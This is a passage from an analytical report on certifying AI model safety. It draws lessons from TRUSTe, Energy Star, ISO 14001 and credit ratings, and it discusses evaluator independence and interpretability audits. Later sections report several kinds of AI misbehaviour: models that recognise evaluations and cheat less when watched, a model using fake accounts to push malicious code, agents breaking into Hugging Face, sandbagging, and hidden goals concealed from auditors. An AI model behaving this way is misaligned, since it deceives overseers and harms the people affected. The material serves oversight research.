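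Second-hand accounts differ on whether the contracts Reuters saw let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan writes that one contract does, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid it. Radar Digital's version fits better with what OpenAI says it does.

An investigation from August shows how such control can work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, and the research group Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand records of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to Radar Digital, the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The investigators said they had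 left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions identified in the report.

METR's terms with Anthropic are probably the best guide to what an independent evaluator can get today. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic did not pay METR for its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR 2026). METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's own report on the model, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

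Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to employees' and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

The first results came out in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning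 on trust.

These terms are still much better than undisclosed cuts, because buyers can allow for missing evidence only if they know it is missing. METR also felt able to disagree in public. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. A certifier's right to publish an unwelcome conclusion probably matters more than its right to publish all the evidence behind it.

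An evaluator that takes no fees can still fear losing access to a firm's models, and even governments aren't guaranteed that access. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its newest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Evaluators that are independent of the developers can also be biased. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. Many people in that philanthropic movement worry about AI catastrophes, so any bias would probably make these evaluators too strict. Buyers would find a pass from a known sceptic unusually persuasive, but they would learn less from a failure.

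### Employees and inspectors

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees speaking openly. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few other details.

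The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

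The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material even if all three researchers acted in good faith. Either way, other employees may tell evaluators less if they think a mistake could get them fired, and evaluators cannot easily notice what employees leave out. Clear written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would protect both sides.

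Few organisations specialise in reading a model's internals, and AI developers want their skills too. OpenAI has held talks with the interpretability startup Goodfire about buying it or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI.

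If OpenAI bought Goodfire, Goodfire could no longer judge OpenAI's models as an outsider, and rival developers would be unlikely to give it their weights. A partnership would leave Goodfire legally separate but working for a company it might later have to judge. Even the hope of a sale could make a small firm reluctant to publish damaging findings about a potential buyer. A certifier could reduce this problem by agreeing not to accept an offer from any developer for several years after examining that developer's models, though the certifier's investors might object.

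### Taking the choice away from developers

A September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, proposes something close to the Gujarat system. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay for the audits, but auditors would not depend on the companies they examine for their next contract.

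The fees would be voluntary, which is a serious weakness. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a firm that customers already trust gains little from a stricter certifier, so the best-known developers might stay out. They might join if a large customer, such as the government, accepted only certificates from the clearinghouse. A compulsory fee would solve the problem more directly.

Congress has rejected this kind of remedy before. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex bonds. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea. The commission never created such a board, and issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

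Another option is to let the buyers pay. Skreta and Veldkamp found that this reduces the bias, but that investors might pay for too little information, since each can hope to learn it from others. A few buyer-paid certifiers could still make the rest more honest. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to rate it. Large corporate customers or insurers could similarly pay for occasional checks on AI models, if developers granted access.

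### Checking the certifiers

Developers could also keep choosing their certifiers while an accreditor checked the certifiers' work by repeating some examinations. In the earlier example, a lenient certifier gains $1 million from a false pass and stands to lose $20 million if exposed. If a second examination catches 90% of false passes, the accreditor would need to repeat only about 6% of examinations to make leniency unprofitable. These checks would put lenient certifiers at risk of exposure even when a model's faults stay hidden from the market.

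Accounting offers some encouraging evidence. Since 2003 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges, although the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to report serious weaknesses in a company's controls and to warn that the company might not survive.

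An AI certifier would be easier to check than an auditor in Gujarat in one respect. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the weights the certifier examined. The accreditor could repeat the certifier's tests on the same model and then add others. The accreditor would also need white-box access, however, so one more organisation could leak the weights.

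An accreditor would also have few cases to learn from. Honest certifiers sometimes pass unsafe models, so one false pass does not prove leniency. Even the fairly accurate certifier described earlier gives a tenth of its certificates to unsafe models when half of all models are safe. If it passes five models, there is a 41% chance that at least one is unsafe. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so the accreditor might need years to tell a lenient certifier from an unlucky one. It could learn faster by giving certifiers test models in which researchers had planted faults.

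The accreditor must also be kept independent. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as one reason to prefer private auditors. But its clearinghouse would be a federal body. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, a supposedly independent division, were reporting informally to the White House. A government that wanted a favoured company to pass, or a disfavoured one to fail, could put pressure on whoever assigned the auditors. Assigning accredited certifiers by public lottery would leave less room for such pressure than letting an official choose them.

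### Too few certifiers to choose from

Random assignment works only if several certifiers can do the job. Anthropic's list of evaluators in October included METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and the company was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Their skills differ, and far fewer organisations could judge whether an advanced model had a hidden goal. If no evaluator could work for two developers at once, the six companies that signed the accord would need six separate teams.

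Suppose that only one certifier is expert. It passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, but becomes lenient when developers pay it and passes 30% of unsafe ones. Two other certifiers are honest but unskilled, passing 60% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. If half of all models are safe and *V* is $100 million, the lenient expert would create a reward for being safe of about $38 million. Assigning one of the three certifiers at random would create an average reward of only $24 million, even if customers knew how good each certifier was. If developers' money made the expert pass half of unsafe models, its reward would fall to $19 million and random assignment would be better.

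Paying the expert from a common pool would be better than either. If that made the expert fully honest, the reward would rise to $64 million, and no second expert would be required. Developers could contribute to the pool now and agree to disclose every examination, while random assignment could wait until there were more certifiers. Someone would still need to check a lone expert's work, and a large fund run by the developers themselves could give them another way to influence the expert.

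More certifiers will appear only if newcomers get enough access and money to learn the work. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes using the clearinghouse partly to support new auditors. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment could also train many people, though mostly under an arrangement where the developer pays. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators is a further difficulty, because the organisations needed to enlarge the pool would have the least freedom. If that right ended on a fixed date, such as a year after the first examination, newcomers could learn without the developer deciding when they had become independent.

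## Standards too lax or too vague to separate good from bad

Even when a certifier is honest, buyers have little reason to pay more for a certified product if bad products meet the standard as easily as good ones, or if buyers can't tell how demanding the standard is. The best-documented case is a privacy seal from the early years of online shopping.

### The privacy seal that the wrong websites wanted

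TRUSTe began in 1997 as a non-profit that approved websites' privacy practices and let the sites display its seal. The companies behind it hoped that private certification would spare them federal regulation, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed the idea. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether online trust certifications identified trustworthy sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It typed a different email address into each form it found, then counted the messages each address received. It also installed programs from each site on a virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

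Edelman compared about half a million popular sites. Of the 924 with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site would have been safer avoiding those with the seal. Complex sites have more ways to fail such tests, so he repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

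A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe probably hadn't rejected the better sites, since most websites never applied. The sites that did apply were worse than average, which is adverse selection.

Sites with weak privacy practices had good reason to apply. The seal cost up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. Some of its rules repeated legal duties, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails, and it set no limit on how many emails a site could send. When Edelman gave an address to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, 485 emails arrived in a week. Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share users' addresses, so a certifier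 could honestly confirm that such a site followed its own policy.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by saying that it refused 12% of applicants and required every successful applicant to make at least one change. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. The objection has some force, because spam and spyware are not the same as a breach of a privacy policy. But many visitors probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, which TRUSTe had not checked.

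Visitors may also have kept trusting the seal after worse sites began to join. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of its members in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so he had to assume that sites hadn't changed since then. If he is right, the early members gave the seal a good reputation, and worse sites later took advantage of it.

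A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local business bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 members in Edelman's sample failed the tests, though a number that small could be due to chance. Its checks were slow, applications piled up, and it eventually closed the programme to newcomers.

In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013, and of letting clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). It paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC (2015) then approved a final order that bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

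TRUSTe failed to do reviews it had promised, but its lax standard would have let in bad sites even if it had done every review.

### How Energy Star repaired its label

Energy Star had a much clearer standard than TRUSTe, but for most products nobody checked whether manufacturers met it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how GAO investigators invented four manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. They obtained it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock and a computer monitor that Energy Star approved within 30 minutes. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the invented firms.

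The investigators claimed efficiency figures that met the standard, so a stricter standard would not have stopped them. Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. Verification worked for two of those four, where Energy Star had chosen the verifying firm. GAO did not examine Energy Star's tests of products already in shops.

Since January 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required a recognised laboratory to test each new product and a recognised certifier to approve it. Certifiers also retest products after they go on sale. In 2023 they tested more than 1,200 and disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94%, according to ENERGY STAR. That suggests buyers can usually rely on the label, but the false-pass rate is unknown because nobody knows how many inefficient products the certifiers turned away.

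Energy Star could fix its problem by adding tests because its standard already specified something a laboratory could measure, whereas TRUSTe would first have had to decide what makes a website trustworthy.

Even a reliable label can mislead buyers. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2014) studied refrigerator sales in the United States. Some buyers were willing to pay far more for an energy-efficiency label than they would save on electricity. Others considered running costs and ignored the label, and a third group responded to neither. The published version (Houde, 2018) adds that the label may lead some buyers to stop reading the more accurate energy figures beside it. An AI certificate could similarly discourage buyers from reading a developer's detailed safety report.

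Manufacturers respond to the label too. Modelling of the same market suggests that without the label, manufacturers would mostly sell refrigerators that just met the legal minimum, and compete harder on price. The label lets them sell more efficient models at a higher markup, so it may save electricity while leaving buyers worse off. An AI certificate that raised prices might still be worthwhile if it prevented harm to people who weren't customers.

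### Certifying a process instead of a result

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment. A factory that wants the certificate must write an environmental policy, identify how it pollutes, set its own targets, check its progress and correct its failures. It must commit to obeying the law, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. Two factories that make the same product can therefore both hold the certificate even if one pollutes ten times as much as the other.

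A good process might still lead to good results. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found some support for this in a 2005 study of more than 3,000 large US sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for earlier emissions and the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to join.

Other studies found that certification had little or no effect. Philippe Barla followed 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec and reported in 2007 that certification did not reduce their discharges of suspended solids or waste water. Allen Blackman found in 2012 that Mexican plants with recent environmental fines were more likely to seek certification, but that regulators later fined certified plants about as often as similar uncertified ones.

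These studies cover different countries, industries and measures of pollution, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Certification may help where managers take the process seriously or regulators are watching. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that certified facilities that put the standard into daily practice performed better environmentally than those that did not. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell the two kinds apart.

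Even the favourable American result would do little to help a customer choose a clean supplier. A certified plant that cut its emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 would have improved more than an uncertified plant that stayed at 20, but would still pollute four times as much.

### When buyers don't know how hard the test was

*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) studies what happens when buyers are unsure how demanding a label is. A buyer who sees the label has to judge both the product and the standard. If the product has a poor reputation, the buyer may conclude that the standard is easy to meet. The paper calls this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't join a club that would have him as a member.

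Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and that buyers expect an obscure developer's model to score 0.33 on average, with low scores more likely than high ones. If buyers know that a certificate requires a score of 0.5, they expect a certified model from this developer to score 0.67. If they think the requirement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the certificate raises their estimate only to 0.50, so the developer loses half the benefit. A developer with a good reputation, whose model buyers expect to score 0.67, would lose much less. A certificate would raise their estimate to 0.78 if they knew the requirement and to 0.75 if they didn't.

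A vague standard most hurts unknown developers, who have the greatest need to prove that their models are safe. Famous developers have less reason to press for a clear one.

More labels make the problem worse, because buyers who can't tell the hard labels from the easy ones can conclude from any label only that the product met the easiest one's requirement. The table assumes that quality and each label's requirement are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that every product good enough for a label gets one.

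| Labels available | Products that can get one | Expected quality with a label | Expected quality without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.52 | 0.05 |

With 20 labels, buyers learn almost nothing from seeing one, because the average product scores 0.50 anyway. But if buyers expect labels, they will think a product without one is very bad, so respectable firms may feel forced to buy one. If buyers don't expect labels, a label would raise their estimate only from 0.50 to 0.52, and few firms would bother. Harbaugh and colleagues show that both outcomes are possible when there are many labels.

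Confusion about what labels mean is common. Harbaugh and colleagues counted more than 300 environmental labels and found that the meaning of a single label could vary. In 2010, for example, 11% of light fixtures but 89% of televisions qualified for Energy Star. A label's meaning to buyers can also change with the firms that adopt it. A reputable firm makes the label more convincing when other firms use it, while a disreputable firm can make it less convincing, which is roughly what happened to TRUSTe.

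One remedy is to make a single label so familiar that buyers expect to see it, even if they don't know exactly how strict it is. Buyers then have reason to suspect that a firm displaying another label failed to get the familiar one. Publishing clear standards is a more direct remedy. Harbaugh and colleagues note that their model suits consumer products better than sales to businesses, which have stronger reasons to find out what a label means. A bank could read the standard before buying an AI system, but most people using a chatbot app would not.

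### AI marks already on sale

AI developers and their customers can already choose among several marks. The IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, offers a product certification that it says evaluates AI systems "against comprehensive ethical criteria". TRUSTe's owner, now called TrustArc, sells a *Responsible AI Certification* that comes with a TRUSTe seal and covers seven qualities, including "Safe" and "Explainable and Interpretable". The "Explainable and Interpretable" standard requires only that a company document its system's decisions and outputs and communicate them understandably, not that anyone inspect the model's internals.

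TrustArc bases its criteria partly on ISO/IEC 42001, the closest AI equivalent of ISO 14001. The standard, published in 2023, applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibility, tests its systems, monitors them and corrects problems. The organisation largely decides what level of risk is acceptable and what its tests must show.

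A company with this certificate has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, which is useful evidence against carelessness but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. Anthropic, which announced its certificate in January 2025, could obtain it without understanding most of how its models work, because the auditor does not have to examine a model's weights or activations. The certificate also doesn't separate two models from the same company, even if one cheats far more often than the other, as Google's worst model did compared with its best in Gray Swan's tests.

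AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to certifying results. It applies to AI agents, such as a customer service agent that can issue refunds. Its requirements cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor reviews the seller's policies and technical safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take actions it shouldn't. The seller has to repeat the tests regularly to keep the certificate.

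| Mark | Main object | What a holder has shown | Internals required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | It follows a process for finding and handling risks | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the seller's safeguards | The safeguards exist and the agent passed behavioural tests | No |
| TRUSTe Responsible AI | An organisation's governance of AI and data | It met TrustArc's criteria in an assessment | No |

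A corporate buyer should learn more about an agent from an AIUC-1 certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But an agent that behaved well only because it recognised the tests could still get an AIUC-1 certificate. Many sellers also build their agents on another company's model, so they couldn't give an auditor the weights even if the standard required it.

The certificate covers the agent only in a particular setting. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that copies of the same agent can behave differently because they have different users, tools and memories. They suggest certifying specific claims, such as what data an agent collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. A buyer can understand "this agent cannot make payments" much more easily than "this agent is responsible", and a certifier can withdraw the first claim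 if it stops being true.

### What a pass mark for internals would have to specify

None of these marks offers a starting point for a standard on model internals, and neither do Brundage and colleagues' AALs, which grade the audit rather than the model.

A standard that forbids a certified model from lying to its users would have to define a lie precisely enough for different certifiers to agree. A model that repeats a popular myth may be mistaken without lying, and one that plays a villain in a story says false things at the user's request. The standard would also have to specify what the certifier examines, including the version of the weights, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the tools the model can use, and when a change to any of these cancels the certificate.

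Setting the pass mark involves harder choices. Suppose a certifier tests 1,000 replies with a probe as accurate as the one in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, which caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 3% of honest denials. An entirely honest model would get about 30 flags, so a rule that allowed none would fail almost every honest model.

If the limit is 50 flags, an honest model will almost always pass. But a model that lies in 1% of its replies will produce only about 39 flags on average and pass about 97% of the time, and one that lies in 3% will produce about 57 and still pass nearly one time in five. These figures assume that the probe's errors are independent, which is optimistic.

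Testing 100,000 replies would make a model that occasionally lies much easier to spot, because it would produce about 3,900 flags, compared with 3,000 for an honest model. But the certifier would need to know how often the probe wrongly flags the particular model being tested. If another honest model produces 4,000 flags, a limit set between 3,000 and 3,900 would fail it. The standard would therefore have to specify how to measure each model's false alarm rate, as well as how many replies to test and on which subjects.

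Someone would also have to decide how much lying is acceptable. A limit of 1% might suit a model that recommends films, but not one that reports on the safety of a chemical plant. More serious lies should probably count for more, since concealing a security breach is worse than flattering a user's poetry.

A standard could name the probe that certifiers must use, or it could set a minimum performance and let them choose their own method. The minimum might be to catch 95% of test models in which researchers had planted a hidden goal, while wrongly failing no more than 5% of models without one. Setting a minimum would let certifiers adopt better tools without waiting for a new standard. It would work only if the planted faults resembled the ones that arise by accident in training, and the standard would need to include evidence that they do.

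Along with the pass or fail result, the certifier should publish how much of the model's behaviour its examination covered and what error rates it expects. Otherwise buyers would be unsure whether a certificate reflects a safe model or an easy test, which is the problem Harbaugh and colleagues describe.

Whoever writes the standard would also have to plan for raising it. Under a 2009 agreement, Energy Star's standards for home appliances may come up for review every three years, or once labeled products reach about 35% of the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. Three years would be too long for AI, since developers now replace their models every few months. A review based on the share of models that pass could happen sooner. As with eBay's stricter badge, though, a higher pass mark would mainly motivate developers just below it, and each change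 would give buyers another version of the standard to keep track of.

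## What inspecting a model's internals can establish today

Behavioural tests cost less than inspecting a model's internals, are easier for other laboratories to repeat, and expose fewer of the developer's secrets. A certifier that could rely on them would have little reason to ask for the model's weights. But the tests provide weaker evidence when a model can distinguish a test from real use.

### Models that recognise the test

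The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs alignment evaluations to look for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. A model that considers this may still behave as it normally would. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

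Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test affects what its models do. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a set of automated tests, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity linked its awareness of the test to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

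*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment suggesting that the effect could be large. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. With one extra line at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post calls its results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment.

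If a certifier failed any model that cheated in more than 10% of such runs, Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra line and fail without it. Gray Swan's tracker recorded cheating in 4.1% of this model's runs, but the rate in real work could be higher if the model detected that some of the scenarios were tests.

Experts can also disagree about what a good result means. During a UK AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A buyer who saw only the improved scores could not tell which explanation was right.

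Reading a model's written reasoning used to help, but Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

An examiner with access to a model's internals can suppress its awareness of being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, because the model had realised that it was in a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a simple remedy. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the activations while the model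 worked seemed to stop it from treating the situation as a test, so the researchers could use their evaluations again.

The other response is to look for awareness that the model does not put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method uncovered cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test without saying so.

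These descriptions are easy to read but might still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with independent methods, and a certifier would have to do the same.

Internals may not stay readable either. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts. It describes more than twenty ways today's oversight methods could degrade, and treats human-readable internal representations as a feature of current systems that may not last.

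### Games with a known answer

Measuring how well an inspection works requires knowing what it should find. In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

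The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model prompts and read its replies. This result is encouraging for inspection, but four teams is a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams could also search the training data for clues, so we can't tell from this game how much the weights alone helped them.

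Another game in 2025 involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators who could use only prompts and replies failed to identify the sandbagging models. That failure is a good reason to try inspecting such models' internals, though it doesn't prove that inspection would work.

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate 56 models. All their main results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, two models learned from sample conversations and two from invented documents that described the behaviour. The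 models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker form of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger form also penalised confessions.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

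The three best tools did not use internals. Each had a helper model write many varied prompts. One made the target continue raw text, with no chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the third forced it to begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%). A certifier might need the developer's help even for these, since chat services do not normally give customers this much control over the format.

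White-box tools helped with only one of the four groups of models:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training to conceal it | Average effect of white-box tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| From conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| From conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

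Inspecting internals helped more in some cases than the averages show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts on the easiest version. With a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. But forcing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model to write the prompts, worked in 15.

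Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this. The investigator got the clue it needed when the model had to write the user's messages and wrote them as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Inspection sometimes hurt the investigation by producing false leads. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. At other times the investigator failed to use good evidence from the tool. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

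A more capable investigator would probably make better use of this evidence than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with their written descriptions beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without its training data. But AuditBench's models may be easier to inspect than models whose faults arise by accident, because Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. The results could therefore understate or overstate how well inspection works, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

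Another limit is that inspection may reveal little about a fault that stays inactive on the prompts the examiner runs, even though white-box access lets the examiner see everything that happens inside the model on those prompts. The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle read the model's activations on 50 general prompts, but one of the hidden behaviours appears only when the model treats its task as producing training data for other AI systems.

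Even the best tool in this experiment would have been a weak certification test, because it missed the hidden behaviour 42% of the time. If a certifier passed 42% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, the reward for being safe in the earlier example would be about $26 million, less than the $30 million that safety costs. The 90% is a guess. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a safe model.

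### From complete understanding to useful detectors

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A test that could do this would come close to what advocates of certification want. At the time, Anthropic's interpretability team was working mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks. It hoped to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they combine to produce behaviour.

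On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. Lindsey argues mostly that this work is needed, because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide and because AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, so developers need to explain what happened.

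The change is compatible with Amodei's goal, because a detector can work without a complete account of the network. But certifying that a model has no hidden goal is a much stronger claim, and Anthropic's team is no longer working mainly towards the complete account that might have supported it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier. Nanda explained that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before asking what they were useful for. They helped suggest unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler tools such as probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

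That division suits certification quite well. A certifier could use probes to check for a list of forbidden behaviours, and sparse autoencoders for an open-ended search. The results would support different claims, because a certifier can measure a probe's error rates on labelled examples, while an open-ended search has no obvious end.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to examine. Most have assumed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is why they built sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated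 concepts at once.

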